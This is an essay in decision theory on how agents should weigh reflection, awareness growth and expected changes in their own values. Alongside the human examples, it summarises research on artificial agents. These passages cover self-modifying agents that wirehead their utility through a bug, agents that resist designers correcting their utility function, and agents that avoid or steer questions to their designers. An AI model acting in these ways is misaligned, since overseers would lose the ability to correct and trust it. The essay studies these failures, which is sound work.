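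London and Mohseni extend Bradley's refinements from credences to values, and relax his rule. Suppose Ana has credence 0.5 that she will take the hospital post, 0.3 that she will take the clinic post and 0.2 that she will go to the university. She then thinks about the two hospital roles, finds them more inviting than she had expected, and gives them provisional credences of 0.4 and 0.35. Her credences now add up to 1.25, so she divides each by that total. The two roles get 0.32 and 0.28, the clinic 0.24 and the university 0.16. The ratio of the clinic to the university is still 3:2, but the ratio of the hospital to the clinic has risen from 5:3 to 5:2. Bradley's rule would forbid that rise. London and Mohseni allow it as long as Ana didn't expect beforehand that the hospital's provisional credence would go up or down on average.

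Mahtani (2020) gives an independent reason to relax the rule. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that reverse Bayesianism gives wrong results in its general form and that no plausible restriction would repair it. On this view, a theory of awareness growth must take account of an agent's dispositions towards propositions it isn't yet aware of. Suppose Ana has never considered that the hospital might merge with another, but if someone had asked, she would have said at once that a merger was likely and would be the end of the research unit. When the possibility occurs to her, she should become less confident that the unit will open, rather than keep the old ratio between "it opens" and "it doesn't".

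As London and Mohseni report, Steele and Stefánsson propose two weaker principles. An agent's credences should equal the ones it expects to have after its awareness grows, and it should not expect its preferences among options to change. London and Mohseni say their own reflection principle satisfies both. Ana can be certain she will come to prefer one hospital role to the other, but she can't expect the hospital as a whole to fall below the clinic in her ranking.

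Steele and Stefánsson recognise that it's odd to have specific expectations about thoughts one hasn't had. An agent can't choose what it is unaware of and is always surprised to discover it, yet it can anticipate that its awareness will grow. London and Mohseni handle this by assigning probabilities to the results of refinement. The economist Evan Piermont thinks that no such approach can work for agents who are unaware of some of their own options. He argues that unawareness produces distinctive patterns of choice, which a model based on uncertainty will fail to capture, however complex it is. His objection threatens the catch-all act more than the example of the hospital roles, which Ana knew about but had never compared. She has some basis for guessing how much she might like teaching, but almost none for guessing the value of "something I haven't thought of".

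### Expecting to move in a known direction

The refinement reflection principle rules out an agent who expects a closer look to make an option seem better or worse. But people often expect this. Suppose Ana knows that she becomes attached to any job she studies for an evening, and that if she studies the hospital roles she will value them at 8 and 14 rather than 5 and 11. She would then calculate a gain of 14 − 8 = 6 from studying them, half of which would come from attachment. As with predictable changes of credence, she should raise the hospital post to 11 now only if she would discover merits she had missed. If an evening with the clinic's brochure would also raise the clinic by 3 merely through attachment, she should ignore both increases, because otherwise she will choose whichever job she happens to study.

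If Ana expects to be disappointed, the calculation instead understates the value of reflection. Suppose she values the hospital post at 8, but expects that on reflection she will value one role at 3 and the other at 7, with each role equally likely to be the better one. Her best option would then be worth 7, so thinking seems to leave her 1 unit worse off. But if her later valuations are the accurate ones, the post was never worth 8. Signing without thinking would give her 5 on average, so she gains 2 by thinking.

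In both cases, Ana must decide whether to trust her later valuations before she can calculate what they are worth. She can't settle this with the reflection principle, because flattery decided by a coin toss can leave the average unchanged here too. Suppose the two hospital roles would in fact suit Ana equally well, at 8 each, but a recruiter praises one at random and disparages the other, so that she comes to value them at 11 and 5. Both of London and Mohseni's conditions hold, and by their theorem the recruiter's visit is worth 3 units to her, the same as the evening of honest thought, even though it improves only her opinion of the job she will take.

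### Concepts that drop out

In London and Mohseni's model, an agent's coarse view is always part of a complete one that contains every conceivable proposition, so any new concept subdivides old ones. A new concept can still cut across an old one. For example, if Ana used to sort jobs into prestigious and obscure, and now cares whether a job would let her follow patients for years, she can combine the two distinctions into four kinds of job and assign a value to each.

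The model fails when Ana gives up the old concept altogether. Suppose that as a student she believed every doctor has a calling, and she valued the job she was called to at 10 and any other job at 4. Now she no longer believes in callings, so no job is the one she is called to and there is nothing left to subdivide. If she keeps her old values, every job is worth 4 and she should be indifferent between the hospital and the clinic, which can't be right. She may have cared about having a calling because it promised work that suited her talents, or because it meant that someone needed her, and she could still care about either. But she has to decide which to carry over, and she can't do that by averaging.

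Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper about artificial agents. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world and the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc argued that the agent then needs a definite procedure for translating its goal into the new model before it can plan again. The reflection principle constrains only the average of an agent's later valuations and assumes that the act being valued still makes sense, so it doesn't provide such a procedure.

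### Do values lie partly in the divisions?

People can also keep dividing their options in the same way after giving up the values behind that division. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up observing Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she might eat something different if she asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly holds her old values, because they survive in how she divides up her options.

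This goes against the usual assumption that how an agent represents the possibilities is separate from how much it cares about each one. In Jeffrey's theory the assumption is harmless, because an option's desirability is the same however finely the agent divides it. Aronowitz accepts that the argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. But people can't consider every distinction, so they plan with a coarse set of options and outcomes, which Aronowitz calls a state space.

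A defender of the usual view can reply that a state space is just a tool for pursuing one's values. Cognitive scientists have made this idea precise by defining the value of a representation as the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with it, minus a penalty for using it. Suppose Ana can plan with the coarse division into hospital and clinic, which leads to a choice worth 8 and has a penalty of 0.5, or with the finer division into roles, which leads to a choice worth 11 and has a penalty of 2. The finer division is better, by 9 to 7.5. Aronowitz agrees that an agent designed to walk through hedge mazes could get its state space this way. Its designer would choose the goal first and then the divisions that best served it, so the divisions would merely reflect the agent's values.

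People's divisions have other sources, including habit, language and culture. In a study that Aronowitz cites, Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim had French and German speakers watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion. This is good evidence that people's divisions don't all come from their current goals, but weak evidence that values lie in the divisions, because someone who marks a new event when a walker changes direction doesn't seem to care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz says that no one appears to have tested whether people's past values persist in their divisions, as Masha's do.

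The argument also rests on what the theory implies about criticism. Hamza cares about birds and picks the option he thinks is best for them. But when he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows a visible coating matters much more to birds. On the usual view, he has the right values and an unsuitable set of options. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly fails to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them. Zaid is the reverse case. He doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with his brother, who does, and picks up his brother's way of dividing up the world. Aronowitz says this gives Zaid a reason to start caring about birds, since it is better to have values that cohere. He could also restore coherence by dropping the habit.

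Aronowitz isn't sure that this verdict about Zaid is intuitive, and there is reason to doubt it, because someone who hunts birds has to draw many of the same distinctions as someone who protects them. Zaid's habits may show that birds matter to his decisions in some way, but they don't show whether he should want more birds or fewer.

How Ana divides her options affects what she can gain from refining them, even if the divisions aren't themselves values. At medical school, she and her friends ranked every job by the department's reputation. She no longer cares about reputation, but she still thinks of that distinction first when she considers the hospital post. She splits the post into a job in a famous department and a job in an obscure one, finds that both are worth 8 to her, and concludes that she has thought enough. She could have gained 3 units by asking whether she would rather teach.

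## How should an agent act if it expects its values to change?

Suppose a friend invites Ana to a weekend retreat for doctors before either job offer expires. She values the hospital post at 8 and the clinic post at 6. If she stays at home, she will take the hospital post. From what earlier guests have told her, she thinks there is an even chance that she will choose the clinic if she goes.

If 8 and 6 are the final values she assigns to the two posts, attending is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, which is 1 unit less than staying at home. But these values might instead be averages over two hypotheses about what she values.

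| | Research matters most (0.5) | Service matters most (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Rural clinic | 2 | 10 | 6 |

If she learns from the retreat which hypothesis is true, she can expect 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 units, a gain of 3.

The value of the retreat, like that of Ana's week of thought, depends on whether she is more likely to choose the clinic if it suits her than if it doesn't. Let r be the probability, under either hypothesis, that she comes back wanting the right post. The right post is worth 11 on average and the wrong one 3, so attending is worth 11r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + 8r. If r is 0.5, attending is worth 7, the same as choosing by coin toss. It beats staying at home only if r is above 0.625. Ana can't work out r from her two utilities and the chance that she will change her mind.

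### Three ways to judge a changed self

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice for artificial agents that can alter their own goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves when this argument holds and when it fails.

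At each step in the model, the agent takes an ordinary action and selects the utility function it will have at the next step. There are three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A realistic agent scores the whole future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self will act. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes that changing its utility function won't change how it acts.

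To apply this to the retreat, suppose that Ana's present utilities are final and that she will value the clinic at 10 if she changes.

| | Value of attending | Value of staying at home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 | 8 | Attends |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 | 8 | Stays at home |

A hedonistic agent would do even better by making itself value everything as highly as possible. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 for ever. They prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than this. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and no longer needs to win at chess. An ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its utility function and replacing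 it, so it may ruin itself by accident.

A realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it foresees that its later self would otherwise stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" for such an agent to do well by its original utility function. They also prove that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will be optimal by the original function in the situations it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

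This protects the original values whether or not they are worth protecting. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. If it were supposed to learn its values by having one utility function replace another, it would want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Ana avoids this problem if her present utilities include her uncertainty, as in the calculation that gave 11. A realistic Ana would then attend the retreat for the sake of her current values.

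The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each action will do to it and can work out the best policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify can harm an agent whose rationality is limited. People have limited rationality too. Ana, for example, might go on the retreat wrongly expecting it not to change her values.

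### Steering one's own learning

An agent that is uncertain about its values may still prefer not to learn more about them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers an agent with credences about which of several utility functions is correct, where its designers define "correct" only by telling it what counts as evidence. In an example he takes from a comedy sketch, the agent assigns credence 0.5 each to the views that it should bake cakes and that it should cause deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, and can ask its designers which is right before it acts.

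If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths. Its present values are split evenly between cakes and deaths, so it values this at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. By its present values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it decides not to ask. But it should score each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, because it will know better then. Scored this way, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

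Scoring by later values led the hedonistic agent astray, so Armstrong needs a further condition. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but won't change its credences until it hears this. Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5, so the agent deliberately stays ignorant. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to ask, and would even give up some utility to do so. Armstrong also lists subtler ways to influence the answer, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, and waiting until the person is tired. Ana would do something similar if she asked for career advice only from friends who had left the countryside.

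To remove the incentive, Armstrong requires that for every utility function u and every act a,

E[P_later(u is correct) | a] = P_now(u is correct).

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, but it requires the expected later credence to be the same whatever the agent does. So an agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already believe it, and gains nothing by not asking.

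Even this equation isn't enough, because some statements combine facts and values. Suppose the agent can produce either cakes or an alternative. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to produce the easy one, and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable informant now offers to tell it that the right one is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will produce one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Its credence in each utility function stays at 0.5, so the equation still holds. But its credence that cakes are right given that cakes are easy drops from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact.

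An agent that meets this stronger condition wants to learn about its values only so that it can act better. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design one, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. The condition also requires that the answers be evidence about something, which designers can stipulate for a machine but nobody has stipulated for Ana.

### An agent that doesn't mind changing

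Armstrong's second design does without credences about correct values. The agent pursues one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. At the switch, its utility becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails),

apart from constants left over from earlier switches. To give the last term a meaning, Armstrong supposes that the signal has a minute chance of failing permanently. The two added terms cancel whatever the agent would have gained or lost by switching. If the retreat changes Ana, she will take the clinic post and value it at 10, so her adjusted utility will be 10 − 10 + 8 = 8. She also gets 8 if it fails to change her. She therefore has no reason to seek the change or to avoid it, and she pursues her old values wholeheartedly before it and her new ones afterwards.

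The drawback of indifference is that Ana can't plan for the change. Suppose she could submit a research proposal today, worth 2 units to her, or spend another week improving it to make it worth 3. She knows the retreat will end her interest in research before the week is over. An indifferent Ana considers only what would happen if the retreat failed to change her, so she puts off submitting the proposal and then never does. Armstrong proves that his agent behaves this way, and concedes that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now and might not look after the mechanism that updates its values.

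Indifference gives Ana no reason to reflect, either. Armstrong says designers could add a preference for learning, but this would upset the balance between the terms. He also wants the agent to resist illegitimate changes and be indifferent only to those its program prescribes, so its designers must decide beforehand which changes are legitimate.

### Planning for a self who will disagree

Economists have studied the human version of this problem since the 1950s. According to Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, they almost always represent it with what he calls a global decision model, a decision tree in which each choice belongs to a stage of the person whose credences and utilities may differ from those of earlier stages.

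Suppose Ana has already promised to attend the retreat and is certain that she will prefer the clinic afterwards. The hospital would let her sign a binding contract today, but at a lower salary, which would reduce the value of the post from 8 to 7. She might plan in three ways.

| | Today | After the retreat | Result by today's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, intending to take the hospital post | Takes the clinic post | 6 |
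| Sophisticated | Signs with the hospital | Has no choice left | 7 |
| Resolute | Waits, intending to take the hospital post | Takes the hospital post as planned | 8 |

Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s how badly naive planners can do. A sophisticated planner predicts what she will do at the last choice in the tree, then works backwards, choosing the best option at each earlier point. In 1976 Peter Hammond extended this method to arbitrary preferences at each point. Ulysses, who expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted, planned this way when he told his crew to tie him to the mast.

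Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that resolute choice can be reasonable too. The planner decides now on behalf of her later stages, and later carries out the plan even though she would rather do something else. Spohn points out that this would make no sense if the stages were separate players in a game, since one player can't commit another. He finds McClennen convincing and thinks sophisticated and resolute choice each suit some cases.

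A resolute Ana does best by the values she holds today, but after the retreat she has to turn down a job she then prefers. We might admire her for sticking to the plan if the organisers had worn her down by keeping her awake, but we would call her stubborn if she had discovered a flaw in her reasons for wanting the hospital.

### Which self's values should count?

Ana may also be unable to imagine what her later values will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised this problem in 2014 for what she calls transformative experiences, such as having a child. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) explains that these experiences teach someone what a new kind of experience is like, which they couldn't have known beforehand, and also change something central to who they are, such as their values. The person then can't calculate the expected utility of their choice, because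 they can't tell how much they would value the outcome. Expected utility theory also doesn't settle whether they should use their current values or their later ones.

The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* argues that the answer depends on the kind of value. Someone who loves Disney water parks but knows they will lose interest within 20 years shouldn't pay to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one. Someone with liberal views on immigration who expects to become illiberal should still choose a liberal policy today for their country to adopt in 20 years. The post treats the first value as a taste, which counts only at the time of the experience, and the second as a judgement of objective value, for which only present judgements count. Friendships fall in between, because people value having them in their lives even when they aren't enjoying them.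 In such cases the post adds up the values of the present and later selves.

On this scheme, Ana has to decide why she values service. If she simply likes that sort of working day, her later preferences should prevail, but if she thinks doctors owe people service, her Monday judgement should prevail. But deferring to her Monday judgement would protect her convictions from careful reflection as much as from gradual drift, unless she grants on Monday that they may be mistaken.

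Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a single rule for all such decisions. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self uses its own credences, because every self wants accurate beliefs and the present one has taken account of what it knows about the others. But it must combine everyone's utilities. It should choose the act a with the highest value of

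Σ P(s | supposing a) · Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(a, s),

where a state s includes the utility function Uᵢ that the person has at each time i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose Ana counts only two selves, today's and the one after the retreat, and gives the later one weight w. If the retreat doesn't change her, both value the hospital post at 8. If it does, today's self values the clinic post at 6 and the later self values it at 10. Attending is therefore worth

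0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × [(1 − w) × 6 + w × 10] = 7 + 2w.

This equals the realistic agent's 7 when w = 0 and the hedonistic agent's 9 when w = 1. Ana should attend if w is above 0.5.

Pettigrew wants weights between these extremes. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. Conservation fits her present values fairly well. Police work would make her value conformity more, and would then fit her new values slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. Under a rule that counts only how well her life at each moment satisfies her preferences at that moment, she should join the police, however much it would change her. Pettigrew questions what it would mean to value something if one were willing to give it up so easily. He also considers asking people which values they would like to have. This helps someone who wishes they cared less about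 seriousness, but people's preferences about their values may change along with those values.

He suggests that the weight of another self should depend on how closely it is connected to the present one, through shared memories, beliefs and values, and through sacrifices that one self has made for another. If a retreat would make Ana almost unrecognisable, the resulting self would therefore have little weight in deciding whether she should go. This is a sensible safeguard against drastic changes, but the weight doesn't depend on how the change comes about. If the recruiter altered only one of Ana's values, the later self would still have a large weight.

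The rule also requires Ana to measure the utilities of all her selves on one scale. Pettigrew measures each self's utilities by the gambles it would accept. Randell objects that this method assumes risk has no value of its own. Mountaineers wouldn't value a climb the same way if nothing could go wrong. Randell thinks teaching can be similar, because new teachers risk becoming jaded and can be proud of helping their students despite that risk. If the risk is part of what makes the job worthwhile, their attitude to a guaranteed outcome won't reveal how much they value the job.

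Pettigrew himself shows that the rule's advice can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He responds that the description must specify everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Ana can't give such a description if she will come to care about something that hasn't yet occurred to her.

### Foreseen gladness and regret

Ana might reason more simply that she should go to the clinic because she will be glad she did. After a retreat that changed her, she might value the clinic post at 10 and the hospital post at 3, and be very glad of her choice. But if she stayed at home and took the hospital post, she would be glad of that too, valuing it at 8 and the clinic post at 6. Pettigrew argues that such gladness is irrelevant because it compares the life she gets with one she won't have. In his view, all that matters from her later selves' values is how much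 each self would value the life she actually gets, which is 10 if she goes to the clinic and 8 if she stays at home.

By the same reasoning, it can be rational to choose something you will regret. Pettigrew imagines a restaurant with two set menus, each of which begins with a pill. The first menu's pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is lemon sorbet. The second menu's pill makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate ice cream. It is rational to choose the first menu, although you will wish you had the other dessert.

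This seems to contradict *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007), which argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Arntzenius defends desire reflection, which the blog post *Regrets?* (2009) states as the requirement that one's present desire for something match the desire one expects to have later. He uses this principle to test theories of choice and argues that evidential decision theory fails this test.

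The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take the closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, then under evidential decision theory the expected value is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. But you know that if you could look inside the closed box before choosing, you would want both boxes whatever you saw, because you would get $1,000 more. Under causal decision theory, you should take both from the start, so you expect no such reversal.

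Not everyone accepts this test. The blog post *Desire Reflection* calls Arntzenius's result surprising. It states desire reflection in the same conditional form as van Fraassen's principle for belief, and argues that desire reflection follows from that principle. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce disagrees with Arntzenius about how much potential regret matters. He defends causal decision theory in cases where people seem to have only options they know they will regret.

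Desire reflection concerns desires that change because a person learns something. It does not rule out foreseeable changes of taste, as a note in the published version of *No Regrets* explains, so Pettigrew's diner is not a counterexample. Ana can't use the principle to decide about the retreat until she knows whether a change of mind there would come from learning something.

### One tree, two stories

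Spohn argues that no rule can give the right advice to an agent that expects its values to change if the rule uses only the information in a decision tree. He describes two pairs of stories. He says the stories in each pair have the same tree, but reasonable people would choose differently in one than in the other.

In the first pair, the person's beliefs may change. A patient has credence 0.5 that they have a serious disease, and can choose treatment. A traveller thinks a train is equally likely to leave at 8 or 11, and can go to the station early or late. The same utilities fit both decisions.

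| | Disease present / train leaves at 8 | Disease absent / train leaves at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Have treatment / go early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse treatment / go late | −10 | 2 |

For now, the first row is better, with an expected utility of 0 against −4. But the patient can first take a test that has a 25 per cent chance of making them certain they have the disease, a 25 per cent chance of making them certain they don't, and a 50 per cent chance of leaving them as uncertain as before. The traveller has a poor memory, and if they don't write down the two times tonight, there is a 25 per cent chance they will wake up certain of 8 o'clock and a 25 per cent chance they will wake up certain of 11. Clearly the patient should take the test and the traveller should write down the times.

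This pair is less convincing because Spohn specifies that whatever the person becomes certain of is true. That assumption suits the test, which is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. But the traveller's forgetting presumably has nothing to do with the timetable. If they wake up certain of 11 o'clock, they will go late, with an expected utility of −4. Otherwise they will go early, with an expected utility of 0. Not writing down the times is therefore worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1. A tree that represented how later certainties relate to the facts would distinguish the two stories, just as r distinguished the two versions of Ana's retreat.

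The second pair of stories is harder to judge, because only tastes change. In both, someone values one option at 1 and another at 0, and can either protect this preference or expose it to an influence that has a 50 per cent chance of reversing it. In the first story, they have just read a beautiful travel brochure and want to book a €3,000 trip. They can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. In the second, they are about to walk down a street full of hawkers and don't want to buy anything. They can ignore the hawkers or listen to them. Spohn's argument requires only that someone could reasonably decide to sleep on the trip and to ignore the hawkers. He doesn't claim that either story has an objectively correct answer.

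None of the rules above can recommend both. By present utilities, protecting the preference is worth 1 and exposing it is worth 0.5, in both stories. By the utilities the person will have when they choose, both options are worth 1. Under Pettigrew's rule with weight w on the later self, exposure is worth 0.5 + 0.5w, which is never more than 1. Since the stories share these numbers, any rule that used them to recommend sleeping on the trip would also recommend listening to the hawkers.

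Spohn thinks the tree leaves out whether a change would put the person in a better or worse position to decide. People are in a better position when they have learned something, and in a worse one when they have forgotten something or someone is about to seduce them. Each person judges by their own standard which position is better. Most people trust their judgement more when sober, but Spohn allows that someone might have learned to trust their rare moments of excitement. He doesn't say how to add this information to the tree or how a rule should use it.

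A defender of decision trees could add hypotheses about what the person really values. If the trip is more likely to be worth taking when the excitement lasts overnight, sleeping on it gives the person evidence about whether to go. Listening to the hawkers gives no such evidence if their patter is just as persuasive whether or not the goods are worth having. The tree would then recommend different choices in the two stories. Spohn grants that a finer tree might separate his examples, but expects that critics could construct new ones. Whoever supplies the probabilities must also have already judged that a calm morning is a better guide to what the person values than a hawker's patter.

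Ana faces the same task before the retreat. To estimate r, she has to predict whether a weekend away would improve or impair her judgement, using only the judgement she has now. If the clinic's recruiter had already persuaded her that she thinks most clearly over a good dinner, she would count her next dinner with him as a superior position from which to decide.

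## Can causal models separate reflection from manipulation?

If Ana no longer trusts her sense of when she is thinking clearly, she could ask what caused her to change her mind. Computer scientists and philosophers describe causes with graphs. Some have used these graphs to explain why an agent values what it does, and others have included an agent's values in the graph as effects.

### Causal graphs and interventions

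A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Each variable has a mechanism that sets the probabilities of its values, given the values of the variables with arrows into it. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Intervening on a variable can have different implications from observing it. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine doesn't.

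The same difference matters for career advice. Suppose half of all doctors are calm by temperament, and 80 per cent of the calm ones work in the country, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The others work in the city. Wherever they work, calm doctors have a 0.9 chance of being content and the others a 0.3 chance. Then 78 per cent of country doctors are content (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), against 42 per cent of city doctors. But the graph has arrows only from temperament to workplace and from temperament to contentment. If a lottery decided where doctors worked, 60 per cent would be content in both places (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3).

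### Values that follow from causal beliefs

Suppose Miriam gives a high utility to being vaccinated and to avoiding the flu. Her utility function doesn't show that she wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. The example comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), which proposes a formula that does:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of an outcome o, and the sum runs over the outcomes xᵢ that the agent believes o affects. The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus its expected value if o doesn't occur:

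Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | do(o)) + V(not-x) · P(not-x | do(o))] − [V(x) · P(x | do(not-o)) + V(not-x) · P(not-x | do(not-o))].

If Miriam learned that she was already immune, the two brackets would be equal and she would have no reason to want the vaccine, though she would dislike the flu as much as before.

Ana's change of mind could work the same way. Suppose the clinic post has an intrinsic value of 5 for her, and she values the valley having a doctor next year at 10 and not having one at 0. If she goes, the valley will certainly have one. On Monday she assumes that if she doesn't go, someone else will with probability 0.8. The impact of her going is 10 − 8 = 2, so the post is worth 5 + 2 = 7. She has long known that the post once stood empty for a year and that none of her classmates wants to leave the city, but she doesn't put these facts together until Thursday. She then lowers the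 probability to 0.6, which raises the impact to 10 − 6 = 4 and the value of the post to 9, more than the hospital's 7.6.

De Font-Reaulx first states the formula with ordinary conditional probabilities and then replaces them with interventions. The example of the doctors' temperaments shows why. If being content is worth 10 to Ana and she doesn't know whether she is calm, ordinary conditional probabilities add 10 × (0.78 − 0.42) = 3.6 to the value of country work, while interventions add nothing. She could therefore revise this value just by realising that contented people choose the country, rather than the country making people content.

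If the clinic post let Ana both diagnose a patient early and visit him at home, and either one alone would save him, summing the two impacts could count his life twice. A more basic limit is that the formula covers only derived values. If Ana's week had raised the clinic post's intrinsic value from 5 to 7, the total would also have risen by 2, but the causal graph would not explain why.

De Font-Reaulx wants AI systems to predict values that people have never had a chance to show, much as we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He isn't trying to explain reflection, and he leaves open what such a system should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

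### Learning the wrong causes

Derived values are only as good as the causal beliefs behind them, and experience doesn't always correct those beliefs. In *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), an agent has credences over several causal models, intervenes, observes the result and updates. Unlike an agent that only conditions, it also has a plan for what to believe if it sees something it had given probability zero.

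One of their examples is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras to collect the bounty, some of the snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. His model assigned this result zero probability, so he abandons the model and withdraws the bounty.

The governor at least finds out that he was wrong. In another example, the members of a tribe pray every morning because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They expect a payoff of 9 if they pray and 0 if they don't, so they always pray, and every sunrise fits their belief. Ana could be in the same position if she believed she could be content only in a prestigious job. She would take only prestigious jobs, be content in them, and never find out that she would have been content elsewhere.

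Halpern and his co-authors also describe an agent that believes one of two actions pays off 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually pay off half the time, so whichever action it repeats comes to look like the worse one. The agent switches between them forever, much as the agent that thought a fair coin must be biased kept changing its mind.

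They suggest that an agent could allow for surprises by putting a value on discovering something it can't foresee. If the tribe thought sleeping in had a 25 per cent chance of leading to such a discovery, worth 40, then sleeping in would be worth at least 10 and the tribe should try it. The true relation between events and utility stays fixed, so this theory, too, covers only changes in derived values.

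### A graph with Ana's values in it

To represent a change in Ana's fundamental values, we have to make those values a variable. We can call it Weight, the importance she gives to service, and draw an arrow from it to her choice of post. Two other arrows lead into Weight. One comes from her old teacher's argument that doctors should go where there are fewest of them. The other comes from the recruiter's pressure, his flattery and his hints that she has abandoned the countryside. Either the argument or the pressure can raise Weight from 0.2 to 0.6, which is enough for her to choose the clinic.

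Unlike a record of her rankings on Monday and Sunday, this graph lets us work out what would have happened if the recruiter had stayed away. If Weight would then have stayed at 0.2, the change depended on his pressure. The test is less helpful if the argument and the pressure were each enough to raise Weight to 0.6, because taking away either one would then leave it there.

Even if we know which arrow was responsible, we still have to say which arrows count as reflection. Counting only causes that start inside Ana would exclude her teacher's argument and include any guilt she induced in herself. We could add a variable for her understanding of the reasons and count only the paths through it, but this would still include some manipulation, because the recruiter could flatter her until she found a weak argument convincing.

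A better test is whether the result depends on how good the reasons are. Suppose a sound argument raises Weight with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.2, while the recruiter's flattery raises it with probability 0.7 whether or not there is a good case for the clinic. Intervening on the quality of the case changes the probability by 0.6 on the first path and not at all on the second. This captures much of what people mean by being open to reason. But to use the test, we need to know which arguments about what matters are sound, and the graph doesn't contain that information. A recruiter could also pass the test by giving Ana only sound arguments and keeping her away from equally sound ones on the other side. We could add a variable for what he leaves out, but we would do so only because we already think that hiding arguments is unfair.

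### Ammann's account of legitimate change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, the legitimacy of a value change, like that of a government, depends on how it came about, so one can judge it without first deciding whether the new values are good.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects jazz has something valuable in it that he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love it. Finley watches the videos a platform recommends, which are increasingly about jazz, and becomes obsessed with it. Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, though both end up loving jazz.

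She proposes that the difference is how much the person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley falls in between, because nobody forced them to watch but the platform may have exploited habits that are hard to resist. We can add this kind of control to the graph with an arrow from Ana's judgement each day to what she is exposed to the next day. To check whether she has control, we intervene to set her judgement to "stop" and see whether the process stops.

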